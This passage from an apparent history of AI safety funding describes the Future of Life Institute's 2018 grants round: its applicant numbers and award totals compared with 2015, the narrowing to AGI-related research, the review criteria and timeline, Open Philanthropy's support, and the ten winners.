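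### The 2018 round

FLI ran a second competition in 2018 with money left from Musk's $10 million. The 2018 figures come from FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) and its call for proposals.

| | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | About 300 | 181 |
| Amount requested | About $105 million | $47 million |
| Awards | 37, totaling $6.7 million | 10, totaling $2.0 million |
| Success rate | 12% | 5.5% |
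| Average project grant | $149,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected size of project grants | $100,000 to $500,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Center grants | Yes | No |

The main change was a narrower subject. In 2015, FLI had given priority to research that would matter for much more capable AI, but had accepted other work on robustness. Applicants who wanted priority had only to describe how their project was a likely first step. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) limited the round to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at all cognitive tasks or learn to. Applicants had to work on AGI directly or explain why their project was a "necessary stepping stone" toward making it safe.

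This change made it harder, at least on paper, to pass off ordinary AI research as safety work. FLI gave a different reason for it, which was that many new groups and funders had entered AI safety since 2015, but most were working on near-term problems of existing systems, and FLI wanted to fund work that still had little money. Reviewers still had to judge the connection to AGI from a summary of at most 500 words, so applicants could end with a persuasive paragraph about AGI, as they could about safety in 2015.

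The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also asked technical AI safety researchers which projects they wanted to see, and published a list of requested topics. This let specialists influence the competition without judging proposals. FLI kept the eight factors for rating impact and added a ninth, on engaging appropriate communities, such as AI safety researchers outside North America and Europe. Only the ninth factor mentions safety, and it concerns whom a project involves, not whether the project would make AI safer. FLI also kept the rule against recast research and the mistaken reference to criteria in "Section III".

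Applicants had 67 days to write an initial proposal, up from 38 in the first round. FLI took 66 days from the deadline for full proposals to the announcement, up from 45. Open Philanthropy had recommended a longer schedule after the first round, though FLI did not give this as its reason for allowing more time. Open Philanthropy also gave FLI $100,000, mainly to help it run a request for proposals on technical AI risk research. Open Philanthropy did not say which request it meant, but the 2018 round seems likeliest because its 2015 grant had paid for the projects themselves. If so, it thought well enough of FLI's first competition to help pay for a second.

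Conn lists the ten winners and their amounts. Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University received $276,000 for mathematical research on controlling universal AI, and Allan Dafoe of Yale received the same amount for a program on AI governance. Two of the ten, Stefano Ermon and Owain Evans, had also won grants in 2015. Ermon's first grant was for work on verification and guarantees of accuracy, and his second was for research on how AI can learn human values when several agents interact. FLI had hoped to draw academics into the field in this way, but a researcher may also change topics because the call for proposals has changed.

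FLI promised the same two stages of confidential review as in 2015, but neither Conn's announcement nor the 2018 annual report describes how the reviewing went or gives the number of finalists or reviewers. The call, which FLI published in December 2017 before anyone had submitted a proposal for the new round, describes the reviewers only as experts in AI, law and economics, repeating FLI's text from 2015.
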